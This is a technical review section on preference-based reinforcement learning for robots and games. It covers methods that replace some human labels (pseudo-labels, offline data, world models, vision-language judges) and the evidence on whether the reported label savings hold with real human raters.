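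## What can stand in for human labels?

Even well-chosen questions need answers, but some of this work can be done without a person. The reward model can predict answers to its own questions, the agent can learn from existing experience or practise in a learned model of its surroundings, and another AI model can judge the agent's behaviour. Like demonstrations and pretrained reward models, these substitutes save human time but use other resources, such as computation, stored data or paid calls to a large model.

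### Labels that the reward model guesses

After a few hundred comparisons, a reward model can predict many of the answers a person would give. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, keep its most confident predictions and train on them as if a person had made them. Researchers call these guesses pseudo-labels. The method runs on top of *PEBBLE*:

1. The software draws random unlabelled pairs of clips from the replay buffer, 10 to 100 times as many as the human labels.
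2. The reward model predicts which clip in each pair a person would prefer.
3. If the predicted probability is above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks, the prediction becomes the pair's label. Otherwise the software ignores the pair for now.
4. The reward model trains on both kinds of label, with four unlabelled pairs in each batch for every human-labelled one.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the two sums of rewards. Training on one such pair changes the model very little, because the slope of the loss there is only 0.01. But thousands of these pairs together push the model to separate good from bad more firmly in behaviour that nobody has labelled.

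*SURF* also makes new examples by cropping. It takes a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps from each 60-step clip in a pair. The two crops have the same length but can start at different points, and the pair keeps its label. When the label is a guess, the model predicts the winner from the full clips and then trains on the crops. If a gap of 4.6 is spread evenly over 60 steps, two 48-step crops have a gap of 3.7, so the predicted probability drops to 0.975 and the slope more than doubles.

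A robot arm trained this way with 400 labels from a synthetic teacher learned to open a window as well as one trained on the true reward. *PEBBLE* did much worse with the same number of labels, and had needed 2,500 in its original tests. Guessing and cropping each helped on the two-legged walker with 100 labels, and worked best together. The gain over *PEBBLE* was largest with 50 or 100 labels.

In comparisons by two other teams, Bai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, the method often did worse than *PEBBLE*. Guessing takes only some extra computation, so it is easy to try, but the sixfold saving on the window task is not typical.

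### How confident mistakes grow

Suppose a robot arm has to open a window, and in the early clips the window moved only when the arm was close to the handle. The reward model may learn that people prefer the arm to be close to the handle. It then predicts with high confidence that hovering beside the handle is better than pushing the window from further away, and training on that prediction makes it more confident. Meanwhile the policy learns to hover, so the buffer fills with clips of hovering for the model to label.

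One human answer can break this cycle. If the model gives the wrong clip a probability of 0.99, a human label for the other clip has a slope of 0.99, about a hundred times that of a guess. *SURF* also recomputes its guesses throughout training and drops any whose probability falls below the threshold. But a person has to be asked about such a pair, and *SURF* selects pairs on which its reward models disagree, so it misses any mistake they all share.

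Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that image classifiers trained on their own guesses overfitted to the wrong ones. Two remedies reduced this, one of which was to require a minimum number of human-labelled images in every batch. The danger is greatest when human labels are scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), also on images, found that the accuracy of the guesses drops abruptly as human labels become fewer.

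The same thing can happen to reward models. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on 100 labels and then on the model's own guesses. Keeping every guess made the model's rewards less accurate than using none. *LEASE* therefore kept a guess only if three reward models were confident on average and their predictions were close to one another. On three tasks with a simulated hand, this filter raised the share of correct guesses from 85.4% to 87.4%, so about one in eight of the kept guesses was still wrong.

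That may be too many wrong labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that reward models based on the Bradley–Terry formula get worse once more than 10% of their labels are wrong. Human raters on Atari were wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so guesses of this quality are less accurate than human labels.

### Learning from a stored dataset

A laboratory may already have many recordings of robot behaviour from earlier projects. In offline learning, the agent trains only on such recordings, without acting in the environment. A person compares clips from the recordings, a reward model trained on these comparisons computes a reward for every recorded step, and an off-policy algorithm uses the rewards to train the policy. Because the agent can't try new actions to check their estimated value, offline algorithms keep the policy close to actions that appear in the data.

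*OPRIDE* does this with ten labels per task, which a person could give in 48 seconds at the Atari rate. Before each question, it trains two reward models and, for each one, a network that estimates returns. It then looks for the two clips on which these networks disagree most about the difference in value.

Suppose one network scores clip A at 10 and clip B at 5, while the other scores A at 4 and B at 9. The first puts A ahead by 5 and the second puts B ahead by 5, so the answer about which clip is better will count against one of them. If they instead scored B at 8 and 2 respectively, both would put A ahead by 2. Their scores for each clip would still differ, but the answer would not help to choose between the networks.

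A reward model trained on ten labels will be wrong in many places. *OPRIDE* therefore lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most. If the estimated value of the next observation is 10, this adds 7 to the target instead of 9.9, so an error in the estimate changes the target less.

With ten labels, the average score on ten simulated robot-arm tasks was 65.3, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The best competing method reached 57.0 with the same number of labels. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. But ten labels weren't always enough. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20 and 80 with 100.

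*OPRIDE* again scored highest on every game in a separate test with human labels on five Atari games. The 15 participants each compared 50 pairs per game, giving 750 answers per game, so this is not evidence that ten human labels are enough.

### What the dataset must already contain

Ten two-way answers contain at most ten bits. That is too little to describe good behaviour, so the answers can only pick it out from a collection that already includes it. For each robot-arm task, *OPRIDE* used 1,000 recorded attempts. A program written for the task produced 50 of them, with some noise added to its actions. The other 950 came from the same program with most of its actions replaced by random ones. So someone had to write a program that could roughly do the task before the ten labels could be useful.

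*OPRIDE* also gives a bound on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $K$ is the number of labels and $d$ measures how complicated the possible rewards are. $C$ is large if the best policy would often be in situations that the dataset rarely shows. More labels shrink only the second term. If no recording shows a drawer opening, even a perfect reward model leaves the agent with no example of how to open one.

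Some of the performance attributed to the labels can also come from the dataset. An offline algorithm that stays close to recorded behaviour may do reasonably well even with a meaningless reward. *OPRIDE* tested this by giving every step a reward of zero.

| Task | Reward of zero everywhere | Ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| Pushing an object past a wall | 81.9 | 102.2 |
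| Hammering | 38.1 | 50.3 |
| Sweeping an object | 29.0 | 78.5 |
| Pushing a coffee cup | 7.6 | 59.4 |

The labels added almost nothing on the simple pushing task but accounted for most of the improvement on the sweeping and coffee tasks. Results from stored data therefore need this kind of check to show how much the labels contributed.

### Planning in a learned model

When no suitable data exists, the agent has to collect its own. It can make better use of each real step by training a world model to predict what its actions will do, then trying out many sequences of actions in the model before acting.

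*UBP2* combines such planning with a reward model, starting from no earlier data. It trains several copies of three networks: the world model, the reward model, and a network that estimates the return beyond the end of the plan. At each step the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest score,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\right) + \gamma^H \left(q + \lambda_q u^q\right)$$

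Here $H$ is the length of the plan, $r_t$ is the predicted reward and $q$ is the estimated return after the plan ends. The $u$ terms measure the uncertainty of the reward, the world model and the return estimate, and the weights $\lambda$ set how much each counts. The agent takes only the first action and then plans again from what actually happened, which limits the harm from bad predictions.

Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 5.0 and a total uncertainty bonus of 0.2, and another has a predicted return of 4.6 and a bonus of 1.0. The planner chooses the second because its total of 5.6 is higher than 5.2. If the plan turns out badly, the networks learn from it and the bonus shrinks. Once the label budget runs out, the planner stops and an ordinary policy trained alongside it takes over.

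On ten robot-arm tasks with a synthetic teacher, *UBP2* averaged a success rate of 76.1% over a million training steps. MRN and RUNE, two methods without a world model, averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. Because these averages cover the whole run, agents that learn early score higher. All the methods had the same label budgets, so the test shows that *UBP2* saves environment steps rather than labels.

Planning by itself explains little of the lead. Removing the uncertainty bonuses and the method's way of choosing comparisons lowered the average to 62.6%, about the same as without a world model. Keeping the bonuses but choosing comparisons at random gave 69.3%. The world model seems to help mainly because the agent can use it to find useful experience.

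*UBP2* needs extra computation at every step. Longer plans improved results on three tasks but took much more computation, and the researchers tuned the plan length for each task, which requires extra training runs. *UBP2* is partly meant for settings where acting is risky, but its bonuses send the agent towards the situations it has learned least about. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would need some other protection.

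A world model can also produce clips for the reward model to label. Liu and colleagues did this with stored data. Their agent acted in the world model, and the reward model predicted labels for the resulting clips. They tested the method on six datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, using 100 labels from crowd workers, and compared it with training on 2,000 such labels.

| Offline algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and guesses |
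|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |

With one algorithm, the guesses appear to replace 1,900 human labels, but most of the five-point gain comes from a single dataset, where the three runs differed widely. With the other algorithm, nearly the whole gap remains. On one running dataset, the score was 60 with guesses and 91 with 2,000 labels. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the recordings, which covered so narrow a range that the imagined clips did too.

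### Asking a machine to judge

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, can replace the human rater. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives such a model a written description of the task and two images of the robot's surroundings. The model first writes an analysis of how well each image achieves the goal. In a second call, it uses this analysis to choose the better image or report no preference. The rest of the loop is ordinary preference learning, with single images in place of clips.

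As with human raters, comparisons worked better than scores. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports that, on every task its developers tried, the method beat asking the model for a numerical score. It also beat rewards based on how closely an image matches the description.

A vision-language model isn't necessarily faster than a person. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports about five seconds per query, close to the 4.8 seconds that Ibarz and colleagues allowed for a human label. At that rate, the 20,000 labels in the standard *RL-VLM-F* set-up take about 28 hours if the queries run one after another. But a model doesn't tire, many queries can run in parallel, and nobody has to be on call. The queries were expensive enough that Ghosh and colleagues ran this part of their study on only some of their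 tasks.

### Ranked lists instead of pairs

People find it hard to put five similar clips in order, which is one reason researchers ask them to compare pairs. A vision-language model can rank several images in one call. Four images can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking can convey up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a pair.

To learn from lists, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best image from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the reward model gives images A, B and C the rewards 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the order A, B, C is

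$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$$

With only two images, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge on three robot-arm tasks. In each round of training, it judged four pairs or four lists. The table shows the final success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Feedback | Calls to the judge | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
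|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with written analysis | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Lists of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| True reward | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No form of feedback did best on every task, and the differences between forms were small compared with the variation between runs. For lists of five on the door task, the standard error was 13 percentage points. Breaking each list into its implied pairs and training on those with the Bradley–Terry formula made no statistically significant difference on any task after correction for multiple comparisons.

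Lists might still reduce the number of calls to the judge. With one list of three per round, training took only 182 calls, and the average success rate on the drawer task was 49%. The five runs reached 0%, 15%, 65%, 80% and 85%, so the result of a single run with so few calls is hard to predict.

Making the judging possible took a good deal of human work. The researchers wrote a description for each task, tried various camera positions, and made the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. The models still had trouble with scenes in which the robot had to grasp something. In a preliminary test, Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, produced no successful policy.

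### A machine judge's own errors

Agents trained on the true reward did far better at closing the door and pressing the button than any agent trained on machine judgments. Part of that gap comes from having only a few hundred judgments, but part may come from wrong judgments.

*PRIMT* describes two typical kinds of error. A language model given the robot's positions as numbers may report events that never happened, such as contact with an object. A model given images can detect whether a drawer is open but tends to miss how the robot moved. From a single image, it can't distinguish a gentle pull from a violent one.

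*PRIMT* queries both kinds of model several times each, varying the order of the clips, and takes a majority vote within each kind. If the two votes agree, the method uses that answer. If they conflict, it favours the image model when the clips look very different and the language model when the clips differ more in movement.

Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a model is wrong 30% of the time on a certain pair, the majority of five independent answers is wrong only 16% of the time, but if the model is wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that learn from their own most common answer. Its bound on the final error includes a term for systematic label errors, and that term need not shrink with more data.

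*ABC-Align* (2026) argues that machine labels have systematic errors, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out, and that removing them requires an outside source of correct answers. Human raters also make consistent mistakes, but the person giving the labels is often the one whose wishes count, whereas a machine judge only estimates those wishes.

### Keeping people for the hard cases

People can be that outside source without labelling every comparison. ROVED, a method from Ghosh and colleagues, uses a small, fast model for most comparisons and passes the uncertain ones to a more reliable judge, either a person or a large vision-language model.

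The small model turns an image and the task description into two vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It adds up these scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. Each label takes less than 0.009 seconds, so 20,000 labels would take under three minutes. Such models failed on these tasks when they were the only source of reward, because their scores were too noisy.

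ROVED compares each quick label with the reward model's prediction:

1. If the reward model finds the label plausible, the software keeps it.
2. If the reward model gives the label a probability below 0.001, the software reverses it.
3. If the probability lies in between, the pair counts as uncertain. Every 3,000 steps, up to 32 of these pairs go to the reliable judge.

The judge's answers also train two small layers added to the fast model, so it makes fewer mistakes later. Without this training, success rates rose at first and then fell.

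On most of eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched *PEBBLE* with half as many labels from the reliable judge. On the drawer-opening task, it needed 80% fewer. When the fast model had already learned from a related task, 2,500 labels were as effective as 25,000. At 750 labels an hour, that would cut the human work from 33 hours to just over three, which is still a lot to ask of one person. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the reliable judge, ROVED needed half as many calls as *RL-VLM-F*.

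The savings depend on recognising which cases are hard. Sending random pairs to the reliable judge gave worse results than sending uncertain ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found something similar when it replaced a language model's wrong guesses with a few correct answers. Training still collapsed when the researchers chose which guesses to replace at random or by how varied the model's answers were. Training improved most when they replaced the guesses that distorted it most, but in that test they identified those guesses using the correct answers, which a real system wouldn't have.

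ROVED can miss errors in a similar way. If the fast model and the reward model both treat a gripper resting on the handle as an open drawer, their labels agree and ROVED never sends the pair to a person. When the reward model is extremely confident, its prediction replaces the fast model's label without any outside check, much as in *SURF*. Having a person label a small random sample of the pairs on which the two models agree would help catch these errors. If a tenth of those labels were wrong, 50 random checks would have about a 1 in 200 chance of missing every error and would take about four minutes.

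## Do the reported savings hold with real people?

Most of the label savings described so far come from experiments with synthetic teachers. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues consider such experiments a good way to compare algorithms cheaply and fairly, but not enough on their own.

### What a synthetic teacher leaves out

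People get tired, and their later answers may be worse. Kaufmann and colleagues know of no study that measures this for reward learning, although survey researchers have found that people answer quite differently late in a long session. Fatigue could do more harm in reward learning because the agent improves as the questions go on, so raters judge the finest differences when they are most tired.

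Raters also misunderstand tasks, get distracted, or repeatedly press the same button to finish sooner. One rater may answer a question in two seconds while another takes two minutes. Higher pay doesn't reliably help, since some studies of labelling work found that it increased the number of answers but not their quality.

Human raters also disagree with each other and with the researchers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of language models in which hired raters agreed with the researchers on 38% of questions about sentiment and 46% of questions about summaries. Each question offered four texts, so random choice would give 25%. On a small set of questions, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time.

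Human raters can't see everything that matters in a video clip. In one of OpenAI's experiments, raters couldn't judge depth in a flat video, so the reward model learned the wrong behaviour. A synthetic teacher has the exact positions and would not make that mistake. The standard rewards for the 2017 robot tasks also penalised strong turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because raters can't see such forces. This made their comparison of human and synthetic labels fairer than it would have been on the unmodified tasks.

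### Human and synthetic labels on the same tasks

On all but one of the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were at best as efficient as synthetic ones and at worst half as efficient. In the worst case, 700 human labels worked as well as 350 synthetic ones. On the remaining task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones. The researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

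On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They often only matched 40% fewer synthetic labels, in which case 5,500 human labels would do about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that raters made mistakes, that different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and that contractors worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels together.

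If the same ratios held for *PEBBLE*, its 1,400 synthetic labels for a walking task would correspond to 1,400 to 2,800 human labels, which is still only two to four hours of work. But each of the 2017 human results comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks.

Ibarz and colleagues had contractors label their nine Atari games, and the agents learned from demonstrations and either 3,400 or 6,800 labels. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results in the other five games. In Pong, the agent needed very few synthetic labels but kept improving as it received more human labels, so a label budget tuned on synthetic labels would have been too small.

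*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared scripted and human labels by training agents on seven stored datasets. Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. Nearly all of the difference came from a simulated two-legged walker, whose score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset and from 66.3 to 59.4 on another. The other five scores changed by less than four points. The small average drop is encouraging, but offline agents stay close to recorded behaviour, which limits the damage from bad labels.

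### When people reward progress

People usually prefer a clip of an agent approaching its goal to one of an agent standing still, while a program that counts points rates the two equally. Human labels therefore reward the agent long before it scores, which is why they worked so well in Enduro in 2017 and probably why they helped in Beamrider.

The same habit can trap an agent. Suppose raters like seeing it move towards a door, so the reward model gives 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, pacing back and forth forever has a return of

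$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50$$

If going through the door earns 10 and ends the task, the agent does better by pacing. But if each step back loses 1, pacing earns only about 0.5 and going through the door becomes worthwhile. Rewarding progress is therefore safe only if raters also mark down moving back. That is difficult with two-second clips, because a clip of the agent approaching the door looks promising even if the agent has already done so a hundred times. This is one way to produce the "reward pits" that Ibarz and colleagues found.

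In Pong and Breakout, the contractors who gave feedback cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agents sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave them an easy hit. The contractors' labels were consistent rather than careless, but they taught the agents a slightly different goal, and more labels of the same kind would only have reinforced that goal.

In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, human raters often failed to notice whether the agent had covered one tile or two. The reward model's rewards were therefore imprecise for single clips, but over 1,000 steps they still followed the true score well.

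### Simulated mistakes

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave the synthetic teacher one flaw at a time and compared *PEBBLE* with Preference PPO on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They ran each experiment ten times.

The teacher that skips questions and the one that calls ties both use a threshold that rises as the agent improves:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

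Here $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the agent's current average return. If the agent earns 500 over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 25 on average and the threshold is 2.5. One teacher skips the question if neither clip reaches 2.5, and another calls a tie if the totals differ by less than 2.5. The forgetful teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight.

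*PEBBLE*'s lead over Preference PPO was largest on the robot arm. Both methods still performed well when teachers declared ties or skipped questions. On the four-legged walker, these teachers worked better than the perfect one, probably because the perfect teacher picks a winner however small the difference between the options. Letting people skip a question may therefore help on hard tasks, as long as they don't skip most questions.

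Wrong answers did much more harm. Both methods often performed poorly with the noisy teacher and with the teacher that reverses 10% of its answers, a realistic error rate for human raters. Lee and colleagues also tried softening the labels to allow for mistakes, much as the 2017 method does, but this helped only marginally. They drew no separate conclusion about the forgetful teacher.

Real raters have several flaws at once, and a large project needs many raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 annotators for each task, each with its own mixture of randomness, forgetfulness, mistakes and ties. With these annotators, *PEBBLE*'s return on the two-legged walker fell from about 1,000 to nearly half that, and it learned nothing useful on the four-legged walker.

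Their remedy limits how much the reward model can encode about any one step. The network turns each step into a bell-shaped distribution over a few hidden numbers, then computes the reward from a random draw. Training penalises any departure from a standard bell curve, so the network should depart from it only where the labels give it good reason to. With one hidden number of mean μ and standard deviation 1, the penalty is

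$$\phi \times \frac{\mu^2}{2}$$

Xue and colleagues set φ to 100, so even a mean of 0.2 adds 2 units to the loss. That is a surprisingly strong penalty, but weaker ones worked worse. On the two-legged runner, the return was about 200 with φ at 1, about 400 at 10, and nearly 600 at 100. The method brought both walkers back close to the level they reached with a perfect teacher.

All 100 annotators still wanted the same thing, since each started from the same true reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* instead gives each simulated user different priorities. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that real crowd labels may also contain several conflicting preferences, which its methods may be unable to capture, and leaves groups of raters to future work.

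### Mistakes that depend on what the clip shows

People make mistakes that depend on what they are shown. They confuse clips that look alike, or miss a ball half hidden behind a goalpost. A simulated teacher that reverses 10% of its answers at random doesn't reproduce this, because it is as likely to be wrong about an obvious pair as about a close one. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) built simulated teachers whose mistakes depend on the clips and tested whether existing methods still worked with them.

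Their main test case was RIME, a method that looks for wrong labels and reverses them. It treats labels as suspicious when they contradict the reward model's predictions. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a 95% chance of winning and the label favours clip 2. The loss is 3.0, compared with 0.05 for the opposite label, so the mistake is easy to detect. If the model gives clip 1 only a 55% chance, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60, and the wrong label is hard to tell from a right one. Random mistakes often fall on obvious pairs, where RIME can catch them, but it misses most mistakes about close pairs.

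Such mistakes may also do less harm, because confusing two nearly equal clips distorts the reward only slightly. Both effects influence the results. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs.

| Task | Wrong labels | Random mistakes | Mistakes on similar clips | Similar clips, uncertain reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 10% | 848 | 777 | 762 |
| Two-legged walker | 30% | 363 | 517 | 369 |
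| Two-legged runner | 10% | 652 | 585 | 562 |
| Two-legged runner | 30% | 473 | 381 | 295 |
| Four-legged walker | 10% | 575 | 443 | 326 |
| Four-legged walker | 30% | 313 | 214 | 156 |

With 10% of labels wrong, mistakes that depended on the clips led to lower returns than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. The most damaging mistakes were usually also in places where the reward model was unsure, because no other labels corrected them there. But the runs varied a lot, and the figure of 575 for the four-legged walker has a standard deviation of 270. On the two-legged walker, random mistakes often did more harm when 30% of labels were wrong.

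RIME often did no better than methods not designed to handle wrong labels. SURF, which trains on its own guesses, was often the worst of the four methods tested. Li and colleagues suspect that its guesses amplify the teacher's errors. A method that needs fewer labels with a perfect teacher can therefore lose that advantage when the teacher makes mistakes.

The error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much mistakes harm learning. When a small vision-language model judged images of a cart balancing a pole, 46% of its answers were wrong, yet the agent learned the task fairly well. An agent trained with the same share of random mistakes failed completely. Most of the model's errors were about images that looked nearly the same, so the agent still learned that a fallen pole is bad.

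These teachers are still programs. The earlier test by Mu and colleagues confirms that people make more mistakes on close pairs, but Li and colleagues leave it to future user studies to measure how often people make each kind.

### A thousand labels for a flying loop

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* trained a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops. A hand-written reward favoured speed around a circle and penalised sideways drift and jerky commands. With 1,000 synthetic labels based on this reward, Preference PPO reached 55% of the return of an agent trained directly on the reward. An improved version that accounts for disagreement within its ensemble reached 88%.

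One person then labelled clips in place of the program. The person saw 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. At the Atari rate of 750 labels an hour, labelling alone would have taken about 85 minutes, so the person may have spent most of the session waiting.

The policy flew the loops in simulation and then on a real 220-gram drone, with no further training. With the same settings, the researchers also used human preferences to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which they had written no reward.

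The person who gave the labels had also designed the hand-written reward, but the labels agreed with that reward in only 561 of 924 comparisons (60.7%), excluding ties. The paper takes this as evidence that the formula misses things an observer values, such as smoothness and timing. That is probably part of it, but a single rater can also be inconsistent, and many of the pairs may have been close. The successful flight doesn't show which explanation is right, since the pole-balancing agent learned from a teacher that was wrong nearly half the time. Repeating some of the comparisons would have helped to distinguish inconsistent labeling from a real difference between the rater's preferences and the formula.

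Whatever the cause, a synthetic teacher based on this reward would have given a different answer from its designer in about four comparisons out of ten. The 88% figure measures how well the algorithm recovers the formula, which may not match what someone who wants a graceful loop cares about.

The drone learned in simulation, and so did the robot arm in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a rough reward, written by a person or a language model or learned from demonstrations, and uses preferences to learn a correction. It learned faster than *PEBBLE* in simulation, where a scripted teacher gave 50 labels every 5,000 steps on the arm tasks. The finished policies then worked on the real arm. This is good evidence that such policies can transfer to hardware, but it doesn't show that a person could train a robot from scratch on hardware.

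### Judging an agent without a true reward

When a task has no true reward, people have to judge the finished agent as well as train it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three annotators compare matched runs from different policies without knowing which policy produced each one. Training the reward model on reasons as well as preferences raised the share of choices favouring the resulting policy from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another.

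In the same test, though, ordinary preferences with an extra regularisation term did just as well as the full method, at 68% against 67% and 82% against 80%. Three annotators are too few to settle differences that small. Blind judging is still a better check than letting the person who trained the agent pick its best version, as happened with the drone.

### What a label count hides

Suppose one method needs 1,000 easy labels that take 3 seconds each, and another needs 700 harder ones that take 5 seconds each. A person would finish the first set in 50 minutes and the second in 58. Both speeds are within the range that Christiano and colleagues measured, so a method can easily use 30% fewer labels without saving any time. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore call comparisons by label count unfair and recommend measuring labelling time as well.

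Methods that choose their questions carefully are most prone to this problem, because the pairs a reward model is unsure about are often nearly equal. In *B-Pref*, with 2,000 labels on the four-legged walker, choosing pairs by uncertainty produced more ties than choosing them at random. The agent still learned better, but the teacher was a program that recognised every tie instantly, and a person would take longer over them.

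The opposite can happen too. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study in which a different way of choosing questions made them easier to answer. In another study they cite, raters used a slider to show how strongly they preferred a clip, which was slightly harder but significantly improved learning. In a third, raters marked the part of the image that mattered, with little extra effort. A plain count of answers does not reflect the extra information that sliders and marks add to each one.

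The smallest reported human label counts, such as the 50 for *PEBBLE*'s backflip, come from researchers labelling for their own algorithms, so a newcomer will probably need more labels.

The reported results also leave out the runs used to choose settings. Lee and colleagues tuned every setting separately for each environment. For Preference PPO on the robot arm, they chose from four intervals between labelling sessions and five numbers of labels per session, which makes 20 combinations. Trying each once with 10,000 labels would take 200,000 labels, or 267 hours of human work. A synthetic teacher can provide these labels without human work, and the true reward can be used to identify the best combination, but neither is available to someone with a new task.

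Careful tuning isn't always necessary. Christiano and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier experiments when they used 800 labels to teach a two-legged runner to move on one leg and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. Xue and colleagues used the same strength of restraint on all six of their tasks. Methods that work with fixed settings are more useful to a person with one task than their label counts suggest.

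Researchers also test their methods on a narrow set of tasks. The four tasks in *B-Pref* are making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot walk, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. All four appear again in the experiments of Xue and colleagues and Cao and colleagues. Years of improvement on these tasks may partly come from choices that suit the same simulated robots. Success on these tasks is also unusually easy to define, whereas people are most likely to need preference learning when success isn't easy to define, as with a graceful loop.
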